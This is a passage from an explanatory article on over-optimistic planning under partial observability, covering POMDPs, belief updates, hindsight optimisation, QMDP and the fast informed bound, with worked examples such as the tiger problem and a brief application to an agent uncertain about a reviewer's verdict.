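# Over-optimistic planning by AI agents under hidden information and uncertain human oversight

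## What the agent knows when it has to decide

Over-optimistic planning means valuing a plan as if the agent will have information that it won't have when it must choose. Exact planning under uncertainty takes a lot of computation, so many methods save work by assuming that a hidden fact will be revealed before the next choice. An agent that plans this way expects more reward than it can collect, and it may find no benefit in looking, listening or asking first. The agent may be a robot in a corridor or a language model that edits files and sends messages. When a human supervises the agent, one hidden fact is what that human will do.

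The vocabulary for planning with hidden information comes from operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) set it out for AI researchers, and most later work uses the paper's definitions or close variants.

### States, actions and rewards

The simpler of the two standard models is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A state describes everything that matters for what happens next, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) gives the expected immediate payoff. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the present state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state or the reward.

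The usual way to total rewards that arrive over time is to multiply each reward t steps away by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and add the results. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret this total as the expected undiscounted reward when the run has probability 1 − γ of ending after each step. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

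A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet. This differs from a plan in the everyday sense, a fixed list of steps, which fails as soon as one step goes wrong. In an MDP the best achievable total from state s satisfies

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The agent picks the action with the best sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. The model allows any amount of doubt about what an action will do, but none about the state the agent is in now.

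### When the agent cannot see the state

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent receives observations but never the state itself. A POMDP keeps the states, actions, transitions and rewards of a Markov decision process. It adds a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) distinguishes two reasons an observation may fail to identify the state. Several states may produce the same reading, as when two stretches of corridor look alike. The sensor may also be noisy. For example, a face-recognition program may report person A when person B is in front of the camera.

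Either defect makes memory necessary, and an example in Spaan's chapter shows how much reward it can add. Two states look identical to the agent. In each, one action moves the agent to the other state and earns r, while the other action leaves it in place and loses r. The action that works in one state fails in the other. Take r = 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.95. An agent that sees the state earns 20. An agent that always repeats the same action gets at best −18, because it succeeds once and then fails every time after that, and one that picks at random averages 0. An agent that remembers its last action and alternates earns at least 18, because it can make a mistake only on the first step.

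Current work on language-model agents uses the same model. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts older preference-based training, in which the model answers one prompt and the episode ends, with training in which an agent acts over many steps in a POMDP. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates the POMDP with a text adventure in which the agent types "go south", reads that it is in front of a garden, and has to act on that partial description while the full state of the world stays hidden. Moves in the game have deterministic effects, so all the uncertainty about their results comes from what the agent cannot see. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) also defines both models, but applies the formalism mainly to agents trained by reinforcement learning rather than those that rely on prompting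 alone. In either case, the POMDP describes the agent's problem, but this does not imply that a language model computes the probabilities the theory prescribes.

### Belief, and one update by hand

Remembering every action and observation works, but the record grows without limit. The alternative is a belief: a probability for each possible state, which the agent revises after every step. If the agent's model of the world is correct, the belief carries everything in the history that bears on future reward, and the full record would add nothing. The revision follows Bayes' rule:

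b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum over the old states s predicts where the action has taken the agent. The factor O then weights each new state by how well it fits the observation, and the denominator rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent in a row of four cells, numbered from west to east, with the goal at cell 3. The agent can tell only whether it is at the goal. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. At the start, the agent assigns a probability of one third to each of cells 1, 2 and 4. It then moves east and does not see the goal.

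The agent first predicts where its move has taken it. It is now in cell 1 if it started in cell 1 or 2 and the move failed, which has probability (0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.067. It is in cell 2 if it started in cell 1 and the move worked, which has probability 0.9/3 = 0.3. The probability of cell 3 is 0.9/3 from cell 2 plus 0.1/3 from cell 4, or 0.333, and the probability of cell 4 is 0.9/3 = 0.3. The agent then observes that the goal is not in sight, which rules out cell 3. The other three probabilities add up to 0.667, and dividing them by that total gives a new belief of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for cells 1 to 4. A second move east, again with no goal in sight, raises the probability of cell 4 to 0.736, so the agent has learned its likely position even though the observation is the same in three of the four cells.

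A planner can treat the belief itself as the state and solve an ordinary but much larger MDP, in which the reward for an action is the average of R(s, a) over the belief. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman argue in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that the agent can't gain reward by deceiving itself about its state, because a correctly built update gives probabilities that match how often the agent really is in each state. This argument depends on the transition and observation models being right, so an agent with a wrong model can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still overrate its position.

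### What foresight would be worth

A policy in a POMDP may depend only on past actions and observations, or on a belief computed from them. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2000) uses the example of a physician who can wait, order tests or operate while a disease may be getting worse. Because the physician cannot see the disease directly, "operate if the test comes back positive" is a policy, but "operate if the patient has the disease" is not. Operations researchers call this condition nonanticipativity, meaning that a decision may use only the information available when it is made.

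A coin gives the smallest example of what happens without the condition. Someone must call a fair coin before the toss and receives 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one. With foresight the caller would say "heads" in every world where the coin lands heads and "tails" in every other, and would always collect 1. That is the hindsight value: the average, over possible worlds, of the best reward attainable if the world were known in advance. No real caller can follow that rule. Either call wins half the time, so the achievable value, the best expected reward of any policy that uses only the information at hand, is 0.5. The difference of 0.5 is the expected value of perfect information. For a single decision with payoff R(s, a), the formula is

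EVPI = E[ maxₐ R(s, a) ] − maxₐ E[ R(s, a) ].

The first term is the average value if the agent could choose the best action separately in each world. The second is the highest average value it can get from a single action used in all of them. The difference is never negative, because the best action for each world does at least as well there as any action chosen for all worlds.

Missing information matters less when the odds are lopsided. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the best call earns 0.9 on average and the hindsight value is still 1, so perfect information is worth only 0.1. On a graph against the probability of heads, the achievable value is a V with its low point at 0.5, and the hindsight value is a flat line at 1. Kaelbling and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Over any finite number of steps, the optimal value is a convex, piecewise linear function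 of the belief, so it never rises above the straight line between its values at any two beliefs. The two-state example is consistent with this, since the alternating agent averages 19 when both starting states are equally likely and would get 20 if it could see the state.

Decision analysts have measured information in this way for decades. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the practice to work by Schlaifer, Raiffa and Howard in the 1950s and 1960s, and points out that the price worth paying for perfect information caps the value of any activity that gathers information about the same uncertainty. No test of the fair coin, however clever, can be worth more than 0.5. The paper also has an example with two departments. One chooses between nothing and an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. The other chooses between a sure $1,000 and a gamble that pays $2,000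 with probability 0.9 and loses $2,000 with probability 0.1. For someone indifferent to risk, advance knowledge is worth $500 to the first department and $300 to the second. The second gamble has the larger swing, but taking it is usually right anyway, and information pays only where it would change the choice. (For someone averse to risk, the gain in expected utility and the price worth paying can rank the two sources differently. An MDP maximises expected reward, so the plain subtraction is enough.)

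A hindsight value is an upper bound on what any real policy can earn, and it is a mistake to read it as a forecast. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) use it as a bound in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, because a decision-maker with extra information can do no worse than one without it. They add that the bound is often quite weak unless the calculation penalizes the use of the extra information. One reason, according to Balseiro and Brown (2019) in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, is that perfect information is very valuable in many problems.

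### The tiger problem

The coin offers no chance to learn before the call. A small problem that does offer one has become a standard test case since Cassandra and colleagues presented it in 1994. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other, and starts with a belief of 0.5 for each side. It can open a door or listen. Kaelbling and colleagues supply the payoffs:

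| Action | Reward if the tiger is on the left | Reward if the tiger is on the right | What the agent hears | What happens to the tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | −100 | +10 | Either side, at random | Moves to a random door |
| Open the right door | +10 | −100 | Either side, at random | Moves to a random door |
| Listen | −1 | −1 | The correct side with probability 0.85 | Stays where it is |

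After the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind either door with equal probability. What the agent learned about the tiger's old position no longer helps, so the agent's belief returns to 0.5 and it has to choose again.

Listening updates the belief by the same rule as in the corridor, but the calculation is simpler because the tiger doesn't move. After one growl from the left, the probability that the tiger is there is (0.85 × 0.5)/(0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85. A second growl from the left raises it to about 0.97, and a growl from the right instead brings it back to 0.5.

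Versions of the problem differ in the discount factor. MIT's lecture notes *Discrete partially observable domains* (2025) use 0.75, whereas the collection *POMDP Example Domains* also lists a version with 0.95. The discount factor affects how far the agent has reason to look ahead. A reward ten steps away keeps about 60% of its weight at 0.95 and less than 6% at 0.75. Because later doors still matter considerably at 0.95, that version is better for studying the value of gathering information, including how long the agent should listen before it opens a door.

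### Two questions to ask of any planner

Even this toy example shows why planners take shortcuts. A complete policy for a fixed number of steps is a tree, with an action at each node and a branch for each observation. With three actions and two observations, there are about 14 million such trees for four steps, and for ten steps their number has 489 digits. Good algorithms discard most of them early, but the problem remains hard in general. Hauskrecht cites proofs that finding the optimal policy over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. He also cites proofs that the discounted problem with no limit on the number of steps is undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case.

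So practical planners solve an easier problem instead, usually by assuming that the agent knows more than it does. They differ in which facts they treat as known and from what moment. The crudest method in the MIT notes treats the most probable state as the true one from the present moment on. Another, QMDP, accounts for uncertainty about the state when choosing the next action, but assumes that the agent will see the state after that. Hindsight optimisation also assumes that, after the next action, the agent will know the outcomes of future chance events, such as where the tiger will go next.

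The overseer's decision can be one of these facts. A state can include a reviewer's standards or a supervisor's readiness to step in, as well as walls and tigers, because all of them affect the reward. Suppose an agent must submit one of two versions of a piece of work, the reviewer will accept only one of them, and the agent has no idea which. Acceptance is worth 1. A planner that imagines each possible verdict in turn, and picks the matching version each time, values the task at 1. If the verdict comes only after the submission, the task is worth 0.5, like the coin call. The agent could reach the higher value only by learning the reviewer's preference before it submits, and any penalty for asking would reduce that value.

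## Estimating a plan's value with hindsight

The agent with two versions of its work overestimated the task's value because it imagined each verdict in turn and picked the matching version each time. Hindsight optimisation uses the same calculation as a general planning method. It is appealing because planning takes far less computation when every outcome is known. The planner then needs only one list of actions, whereas a policy for an uncertain world must include a response to everything that might happen.

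### Sample, solve, average

The method works with futures. A future fixes every chance outcome in advance: for each state, action and time step, it specifies which state would follow. If the agent can't see its present state, the future fixes that too. Drawing a future removes all uncertainty and leaves a determinisation of the original problem, which an ordinary planner can solve. To choose one action, the agent goes through these steps:

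1. Take one of the actions available now and draw the state it leads to.
2. Draw a future for everything that happens after that.
3. Find the sequence of actions that earns the most in that future.
4. Repeat with more futures, average the totals and add the action's immediate reward.
5. Do the same for every other action, then execute the one with the highest average.

The agent sees what actually happens, then repeats the process from the resulting state with a new set of futures. With ten actions and 30 futures for each, it must solve 300 deterministic problems to make one decision.

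For a fixed number of remaining steps and no discounting, the score of an action is

Q_hs(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) V_hs(s′),

where V_hs(s′) is the hindsight value of the next state. Only the first action is the same in every future. From the second step on, each future gets its own best sequence, as if the agent could tell which future it was in, and this is where the optimism enters.

Lecture slides by Helmert and Keller (2019), *Asymptotically Suboptimal Monte-Carlo Methods*, show the size of the effect on a 20-cell grid. In some cells, each attempt to leave fails with probability 0.6. Each sample fixes how many attempts every cell will take, and the planner finds the lowest-cost route given those numbers. After 1,000 samples, the estimated cost from the start is about 7.6. Simulating one fixed policy, which does not use those numbers, gives about 10.1. Apart from sampling error,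 the best achievable cost without hindsight lies between the two.

### Why the hindsight value is an upper bound

Write F for a future and R(π, F) for the total reward that policy π collects in it. The achievable value and the hindsight value differ only in the order of two operations:

V* = max over π of E[ R(π, F) ],

V_hs = E[ max over π of R(π, F) ].

The inequality V_hs ≥ V* holds because, in each future F, the reward R(π, F) of any policy π is at most the reward of the policy that does best in that future. Averaging both sides over the futures gives E[R(π, F)] ≤ V_hs for every policy, including the one with the highest average reward, V*.

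V_hs and V* are equal only if a single policy is best in practically every future. The argument that V_hs is at least V* applies to the exact average over all futures. An average over 30 sampled futures only estimates V_hs, and an unlucky sample can put that estimate below V*.

*What type of inference is planning?* (2024) derives the same inequality for a utility that averages the exponential of the reward, again by moving the maximum inside the average. The inequality reverses when a planner minimises cost. *Efficient Parking Search using Shared Fleet Data* (2024) applies the method to drivers looking for a free space. The hindsight cost is then a lower bound on the cost a driver should expect, so the method makes the plan look better than it is in both cases.

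Some planners use the hindsight value only as an upper bound on what any policy could earn. *DESPOT* (2016) describes a search method for POMDPs that draws a set of scenarios, each with a fixed starting state and fixed random numbers, and computes the hindsight value of each to get this bound. The search can then drop a branch whose upper bound is lower than what another branch already achieves. Overestimates waste computing time but don't by themselves mislead the agent. Hindsight optimisation is riskier because it chooses the action with the highest upper bound.

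### Packets that arrive whatever the agent does

The method comes from the control of communication networks. In *A framework for simulation-based network control via hindsight optimization*, Chong, Givan and Chang (2000) use a statistical model of traffic to generate traces of what may arrive. For each trace, they find the control that an optimal controller would apply if it knew the whole trace beforehand. They average the resulting utilities, note that this average is an upper bound, and choose the control with the highest average. They report that the method was effective on both problems they tested, congestion control and the scheduling of several classes of traffic. In his thesis *On-line sampling-based control for network queueing problems*, Chang places the method among techniques that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, take one action and plan again.

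Scheduling suits the method because the uncertainty doesn't depend on the actions. The same packets arrive later whichever packet a router sends first, and the router observes them without having to act to get that information. In one example, a router can send one packet per time slot. Packet A is worth 3 and expires after the first slot. Packet B is worth 4 and expires after the second. With probability 0.5, a packet C worth 5 arrives for the second slot only.

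| First packet sent | Total if C arrives | Total if C does not arrive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Whichever is better in that future | 9 | 7 | 8 |

The hindsight value of the starting position is 8, and no real router can average more than 7.5. But the method compares the first two rows, each of which has the same first packet in both futures, and it correctly sends A. Its scores of 7.5 and 6.5 are exact, because the router will know whether C has arrived when it makes its second choice.

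*Anticipatory On-line Planning* (Burns, Benton and colleagues) found the same advantage with drones that serve observation requests. The requests arrive at random from a known distribution, regardless of what the drones do. On a scale where a greedy planner scores 0 and an oracle that knows the future scores 1, a planner that reacted only to current requests scored near 0, and hindsight optimisation scored highest. Hindsight optimisation also came close to the oracle in a manufacturing problem with randomly arriving orders.

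### When the agent's own actions may fail

The method behaves differently when chance determines whether an action works. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, extended it from scheduling to tasks with a goal, where actions can fail. In one of their examples, the agent can try only one of two risky actions, each of which reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails permanently. The achievable value is therefore 0.5.

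If the two outcomes are independent, both actions fail in a quarter of the sampled futures. In the other three quarters, at least one action works, and the planner picks one that does. The hindsight value is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Suppose instead that the simulator draws a single random number for both actions, and that the first action succeeds when the number is below 0.5 and the second when it is above. Each action still succeeds half the time, but in every future exactly one of them works, so the hindsight value is 1. If both actions succeed when the number is below 0.5, they succeed or fail together, so choosing between them gains nothing and the hindsight value falls to the correct 0.5.

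All three simulators correctly represent the same problem. An MDP specifies the outcome probabilities for each action separately. It doesn't specify how the outcomes of different actions are correlated, because the agent takes only one of them. This correlation affects the hindsight value but not the achievable value. A programmer who shares random numbers between actions to reduce noise can therefore change the hindsight estimate from 0.5 to 1 without changing any probability in the MDP.

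### A still more optimistic estimate

Hindsight optimisation at least weights good and bad futures by how likely they are. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a planner that ignores these probabilities. It turns the task into a deterministic one and uses FF, a fast deterministic planner, to find a plan. It follows that plan until something unexpected happens, then plans again from the state it has reached.

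The planner has two versions. The single-outcome version keeps only the most likely result of each action. The all-outcomes version turns every possible result into a separate action that the planner can choose, so it treats an attempt that works one time in a hundred as certain to work. An ideal all-outcomes planner assigns the two risky actions a value of 1, even if each chance of success falls to 0.01. In that case, hindsight optimisation with independent futures would give 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02.

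If the deterministic planner finds the best plan, the all-outcomes estimate can't be lower than the hindsight value, because it uses the best future instead of averaging over futures. The single-outcome estimate has no fixed place in this order, and it can also be too low. In a travel problem from the 2004 planning competition, keeping only the most likely outcomes left no route to the goal, so the single-outcome version failed every trial, while the all-outcomes version succeeded in all of them.

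FF-Replan still did very well in competition. The single-outcome version won the 2004 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, where most of the other entries solved MDPs. The all-outcomes version didn't enter in 2006, but its developers ran it on that year's 135 problems. It came first in five of the nine domains and second in the other four, with a better overall record than the official winner.

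The competition problems explain much of this. In blocksworld, where a robot arm stacks blocks in a given order, a dropped block lands on the table and the arm can pick it up again, so a planner that never expects to drop anything loses only a little time. Such a planner does badly where mistakes can't be undone. In the 2004 version of exploding blocksworld, a block that is put down may destroy what lies beneath it. The single-outcome version failed every trial in that domain. The all-outcomes version failed most of them but was the only planner in the comparison to succeed at all. The 2006 problems in that domain were much easier, because a planner could mostly ignore the explosions. In 2006 the all-outcomes version also succeeded in more than 80% of trials in a domain about driving with a risk of flat tyres. Yoon and colleagues found that many of those instances needed no care over the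 route, and that the planner had been lucky on some of the others. Competition scores like this depend on how forgiving the test problems are as well as on how good the planner is.

### When an inflated value still picks the right action

An agent needs the order of its actions to be right, and it can live with scores that are all too high. Let I(a) be the inflation of action a, meaning its hindsight score minus the value the agent could really achieve after taking it. If the planner chooses action h and the best action is b, then h has a hindsight score at least as high as b. Subtracting the inflation from both scores gives

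loss from choosing h ≤ I(h) − I(b).

Inflating every action's estimated value by 100 does no harm, but a much smaller inflation can change the planner's choice if it favours the wrong action. Suppose the two risky actions become available only after the planner goes through a door. If their outcomes are independent, the method estimates the value of going through the door at 0.75, when its true value is 0.5. If the alternative is a safe action that succeeds with probability 0.8, the planner rightly takes it. If the safe action succeeds with probability 0.7, the planner goes through the door and gives up 0.2 in probability of success. If the two risky actions were available immediately, the method would correctly value each at 0.5, because it fixes the first action before using hindsight.

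In an example from Helmert and Keller, one action leads to a choice between a certain cost of 10 and a gamble that costs 20 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Another action leads to a certain cost of 6. With hindsight, the agent gambles in the 60% of futures where the gamble costs nothing and accepts the cost of 10 in the rest, for an average of 4. The planner therefore prefers the first action. But the agent must choose without knowing the gamble's outcome, so its best option is to gamble, at an average cost of 8. More samples do not correct the error, because the estimates converge to 4 and 6.

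Mercier and Van Hentenryck (2007), in *Performance Analysis of Online Anticipatory Algorithms for Large Multistage Stochastic Integer Programs*, analysed such errors through a quantity called the anticipatory gap. It is the expected loss from having to commit to one action now, when the best action differs from future to future:

gap(s) = V_hs(s) − maxₐ Q_hs(s, a).

In the packet example the gap is 8 − 7.5 = 0.5, and for the two risky actions with independent futures it is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The gap is useful because it adds up. By definition, the hindsight value of a state is the gap there, plus the immediate reward of the chosen action, plus the expected hindsight value of the next state. Replacing that last term in the same way, step after step until the task ends, gives

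reward the planner really earns = V_hs(start) − expected sum of the gaps it meets.

No policy can earn more than V_hs, so the planner falls short of the best policy by at most the expected sum of the gaps. If the gaps are small, the planner's decisions are therefore near-optimal, provided the averages are accurate and the number of remaining steps decreases as the agent acts. Large gaps don't show whether the decisions are good or bad, since the packet router has a gap of 0.5 and still chooses perfectly.

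Results in operations research fit this. *An anytime multistep anticipatory algorithm for online stochastic combinatorial optimization* (2011) says the one-step version of the method ignores nonanticipativity in the future, and reports near-optimal decisions on several problems, including vehicle fleet management. In such problems, the uncertainty typically comes from outside and resolves with time.

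Dooms and Van Hentenryck studied project scheduling, where the uncertainty also comes from outside but what the planner observes depends on its actions. For instance, a task's length may not depend on the schedule, but the planner learns it only by carrying out the task. They found a much larger gap in this setting. After they added techniques to reduce the gap, the method clearly outperformed the leading dynamic-programming approach. An agent that has to guess a reviewer's preference faces this second kind of problem, because its actions don't change the preference but it can learn the preference only by asking or submitting.

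### A guarantee, and the trouble with waiting

Yoon and colleagues also looked for conditions that guarantee the method is effective at reaching a goal. Their Theorem 1 applies to independent futures.

Suppose a task has finitely many states and a fixed number of steps, and is worth 1 if the agent reaches the goal in time and 0 otherwise. If no policy is certain to succeed from the present state, then every action has at least one possible outcome that leads to a state from which no policy is certain to succeed in the remaining steps, because otherwise taking that action would be the first step of a policy that is certain to succeed. The same holds at those later states. When the outcomes are independent, there is some chance, perhaps tiny, that a single future contains all these bad outcomes. No sequence of actions reaches the goal in that future, so the hindsight value is below 1.

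If futures are independent, a hindsight value of exactly 1 means that some policy is certain to succeed. An agent will reach the goal if it knows these values exactly, always takes an action with value 1, and counts down to the deadline. The argument fails when futures are correlated, as with the two risky actions. If one succeeds exactly when the other fails, they never both fail, so a gamble at even odds gets the same value as a safe route.

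Even with independent futures, the guarantee only separates plans that are certain to succeed from all others. It doesn't ensure that a plan with a 0.9 chance of success ranks above one with a 0.6 chance. It also requires exact values. If a plan fails with probability 0.01, a sample of 30 futures will contain no failures about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74), and the plan's estimated value can then be 1.

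Hindsight can also overestimate a plan's value by more when the agent has more steps. Suppose that at each step the agent can either wait, using a no-op that changes nothing, or make an attempt that succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails for good. No policy can succeed more than half the time, so the achievable value is 0.5 however many steps the agent has. With hindsight, the agent knows when an attempt would succeed and waits until then. If outcomes are independent across steps, the chance that an attempt would succeed on at least one of n steps is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is 0.999 for ten steps. With no limit on the number of steps, it is 1.

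This error can also make the agent choose badly. An attempt now scores 0.5, while waiting with nine steps left scores 0.998. An agent that plans ten steps ahead at every decision therefore faces the same choice each time and never makes an attempt. It earns 0, whereas a single attempt would have earned 0.5 on average. If the agent instead counts down to a real deadline, it makes an attempt at the end and earns 0.5 on average.

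The agent could also wait forever when the goal is certain. If a safe path takes three steps and the planner always looks ten steps ahead, starting the path now and starting it after a no-op both have value 1, so the agent could choose the no-op every time. A small penalty per step would break this tie, but it would fix the first case only if it outweighed the imagined gain from waiting.

### The experiments of 2008

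Yoon and colleagues tested their planner on competition problems and on others where the probabilities affect the choice of plan. It outperformed several probabilistic planners, including FF-Replan, on many of these problems. The results are dated, but they directly compare averaging over futures with picking a favourable one.

Averaging over futures helps in a driving task where any move may cause a flat tyre and only the long route has spare tyres. A planner that assumes the tyres will hold takes the short route. A planner that averages over futures takes the long route, where it can always recover, because many of those futures include flat tyres. This is close to the situation in the guarantee because one route is certain to succeed and sampled failures lower the score of the other.

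Averaging takes more computing time. FF-Replan solves one deterministic problem and follows the plan until something goes wrong, whereas hindsight optimisation solves many such problems before each move. Where mistakes are easy to undo, as in blocksworld, the extra computation helps little. In their own tests, Burns and colleagues report almost no planning time for the reactive planner and between 0.002 and 10 seconds for hindsight optimisation.

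However, the experiments do not test the theorem, because the implementation used correlated futures, in which the outcomes of different actions are linked, and the theorem does not cover those. Good results on the test problems therefore do not show that the method will work on a task where one of two gambles succeeds in every sampled future.

### Very large sets of actions

Solving a separate problem for every action becomes impractical when each action is a combination of smaller ones. An administrator who may reboot any five of 40 computers has more than 650,000 choices. Issakkimuthu, Fern and colleagues (2015), in *Hindsight Optimization for Probabilistic Planning with Factored Actions*, avoid listing every combination by writing all the sampled futures into one integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables take whole-number values. Each future has its own copy of the state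 and action variables, linked only by the requirement that the first action be the same in every future. They prove that an optimal solution gives the same action and value as solving for each action separately on the same futures, if ties are broken in the same way.

With five futures and up to 180 seconds per decision, this planner averaged a reward of 1,510 on the largest computer-administration problem, against 1,272 for PROST, a tree-search planner that had won the 2011 competition. On the largest problem based on the Game of Life, it averaged 724 against PROST's 579. PROST did better on all six elevator problems, where the new planner's solver often ran out of time before finding an optimal plan. On one of them, the solver finished only about 22% of the programs. Adding futures can lower the reward for the same reason. In a traffic problem, going from five to ten futures cut the share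 of programs solved to optimality from 98% to 59%, and the reward fell.

The failure on their Navigation problem has a different cause, and more computing time would not fix it. A robot must reach a goal by a long safe path or by one of several short paths on which it may be destroyed. Once it enters the risky area, it can't go back. The planner's reward stayed close to the minimum of −40 for every number of futures the researchers tried, and PROST did significantly better.

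A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step before it reaches the goal, over a run of 40 steps, so a destroyed robot ends with −40. One path is known to be safe and takes 20 steps, for a score of −20. Three other paths start at a junction and take five steps each, but each has an independent 0.6 probability of destroying the robot. A robot that goes to the junction and picks a path without knowing which are safe averages 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × (−40) = −26. The hindsight estimate instead assumes that the robot picks a safe path whenever there is one. At least one of the three is safe in 78.4% of futures, so the junction scores 0.784 × (−5) + 0.216 × (−40), or about −12.6, and the planner chooses it over the 20-step path. Adding more paths with the same risk would raise the junction's score further, even though the robot can't tell in advance which ones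 are safe.

### Robots in places they do not know

The same sampling can cover unknown facts about the present. Kiesel and Ruml's *Planning Under Temporal Uncertainty Using Hindsight Optimization* applies it to an office robot that doesn't know where an object is, how long an action will take or when people will come and go. In one example, an owner leaves at some time between 5:00 and 5:30 and would like a coffee for the journey. Every sampled world contains an exact departure time, so the planner can schedule other errands right up to that minute, whereas the real robot has to allow for an early departure. Kiesel and Ruml present the method as a simple baseline for more complex planners and acknowledge that its way of choosing actions is "unsound".

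In *Open World Planning for Robots via Hindsight Optimization*, Kiesel, Burns and colleagues had a robot search a partly unknown building for injured people. Each world their generator draws is a complete floor plan that matches what the robot has seen so far, with victims in plausible places. For a simulated building with 100 places and ten victims, they estimate about 10⁵² possible maps and 10¹³ arrangements of victims on each. The planner sampled 256 worlds per decision, and the slowest decision in each run took 2.7 seconds on average.

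When victims were equally likely to be anywhere in the building, a hand-written controller that only explored did best, with the hindsight planner not far behind. When the planner had information that all victims were in one part of the building, it outperformed the controller, which could not use that information. The researchers also ran a physical robot ten times at each of three deadlines, in a hallway with three simulated victims. With one minute, it found one victim in six runs and none in the other four. With ten minutes, it found at least one victim in every run, and all three in two or three runs (the paper's text and table differ). The robot returned before the deadline in every run.

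Kiesel and colleagues think the main weakness is that sampling can miss unlikely worlds that matter a great deal. A hazard present in one building in a thousand is missing from all 256 samples about 77% of the time, and the planner then plans as if the hazard did not exist. They suggest importance sampling, which draws such worlds more often than their probability implies and gives them less weight in the average.

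Kiesel and colleagues also needed to add a rule before their robot would look for anything. In a sampled building, the planner already has the location of every victim, so a plan could report a person the robot has never seen. The rule requires the robot to sense whether a guessed fact is true before taking any action that relies on it. The planner then includes the sensing because it can't complete the plan otherwise, but its estimate counts only the effort of sensing, not the value of what the robot might learn.

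## Deciding whether to gather information first

Kiesel's robot looked for victims only because a rule forced it to sense before acting on a guess. Without such a rule, the planner has to work out when looking, listening or asking is worthwhile. An informative action is one whose benefit comes from what it reveals, so a planner that expects to know the hidden state soon anyway has no reason to take one for its information, though it may take one for other reasons. The tiger problem, which is small enough to solve by hand, shows when such a planner chooses correctly and when it doesn't.

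### When each planner assumes the state is known

QMDP comes from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. The planner first solves the problem as an ordinary MDP, as if the agent could always see the state. This gives V_MDP(s), the best total from each state for a fully informed agent, and from it the value of each action in each state:

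Q_MDP(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V_MDP(s′).

The planner then averages these values over the belief b and takes the action with the highest average:

V_QMDP(b) = maxₐ Σ b(s) Q_MDP(s, a).

QMDP requires the first action to be the same in every state, because the agent doesn't know which state it is in. From the second step on, it uses the best action for each state. It is slightly less optimistic than hindsight optimisation because it doesn't let the agent foresee chance events. Its estimate is still never below the achievable value, by the same argument as for the hindsight value.

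Hauskrecht proposed the fast informed bound as a tighter estimate that takes some account of what the agent can't see. Poupart (2013), in *POMDP Bounds*, explains the difference in terms of what an action may depend on. Under QMDP it may depend on the current state. Under the fast informed bound it may depend on the previous state, together with the last action and the observation that followed. The formula is

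Q_FIB(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₒ maxₐ′ Σ T(s, a, s′) O(s′, a, o) Q_FIB(s′, a′),

where the inner sum runs over the new states s′. For each observation o, the planner must choose one next action a′ for all the new states that could have produced it. The choice may still differ with the old state s, which the real agent never sees. As with QMDP, the planner averages Q_FIB over the belief to score the actions available now.

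The table gives results for the tiger problem at even odds with a discount factor of 0.95. It also includes Hauskrecht's "MDP approximation", which averages V_MDP over the belief.

| Method | What the first action may depend on | What later actions may depend on | Value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP approximation | The true state | The true state | 200 |
| QMDP | The belief | The true state | 189 |
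| Fast informed bound | The belief | The previous state, last action and observation | 87.2 |
| Exact solution | The belief | The belief | 19.4 |

Hauskrecht proves that the four values come in this order in every problem, though some may be equal. The methods differ only in where they take the maximum over actions relative to the sums over states. Moving the maximum inside a sum lets the agent choose separately for each term, which can raise the total but never lower it. It also greatly reduces the computation, because the planner stores only one value per state and action, while the number of pieces in an exact solution can grow exponentially with the number of observations at each update.

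### The tiger problem at even odds

With the payoffs given earlier (10 for the safe door, −100 for the tiger's and −1 for listening), an agent that always sees the tiger opens the safe door at every step and collects 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200. QMDP assumes this total from the second step on, which is worth 0.95 × 200 = 190 now. Its values for the first step are therefore

- safe door: 10 + 190 = 200
- tiger's door: −100 + 190 = 90
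- listening: −1 + 190 = 189

At even odds, either door averages 145, so QMDP listens and values its position at 189.

For the fast informed bound, let v be the value at even odds and m the value when the agent knows where the tiger is. When the agent knows, it opens the safe door. The tiger then moves at random, and knowing its old position doesn't help, so m = 10 + 0.95v. At even odds, the agent listens. Under the bound, it then learns where the tiger was when it listened, and the tiger hasn't moved since, so v = −1 + 0.95m. Solving these equations gives v = 8.5/0.0975, or about 87.2.

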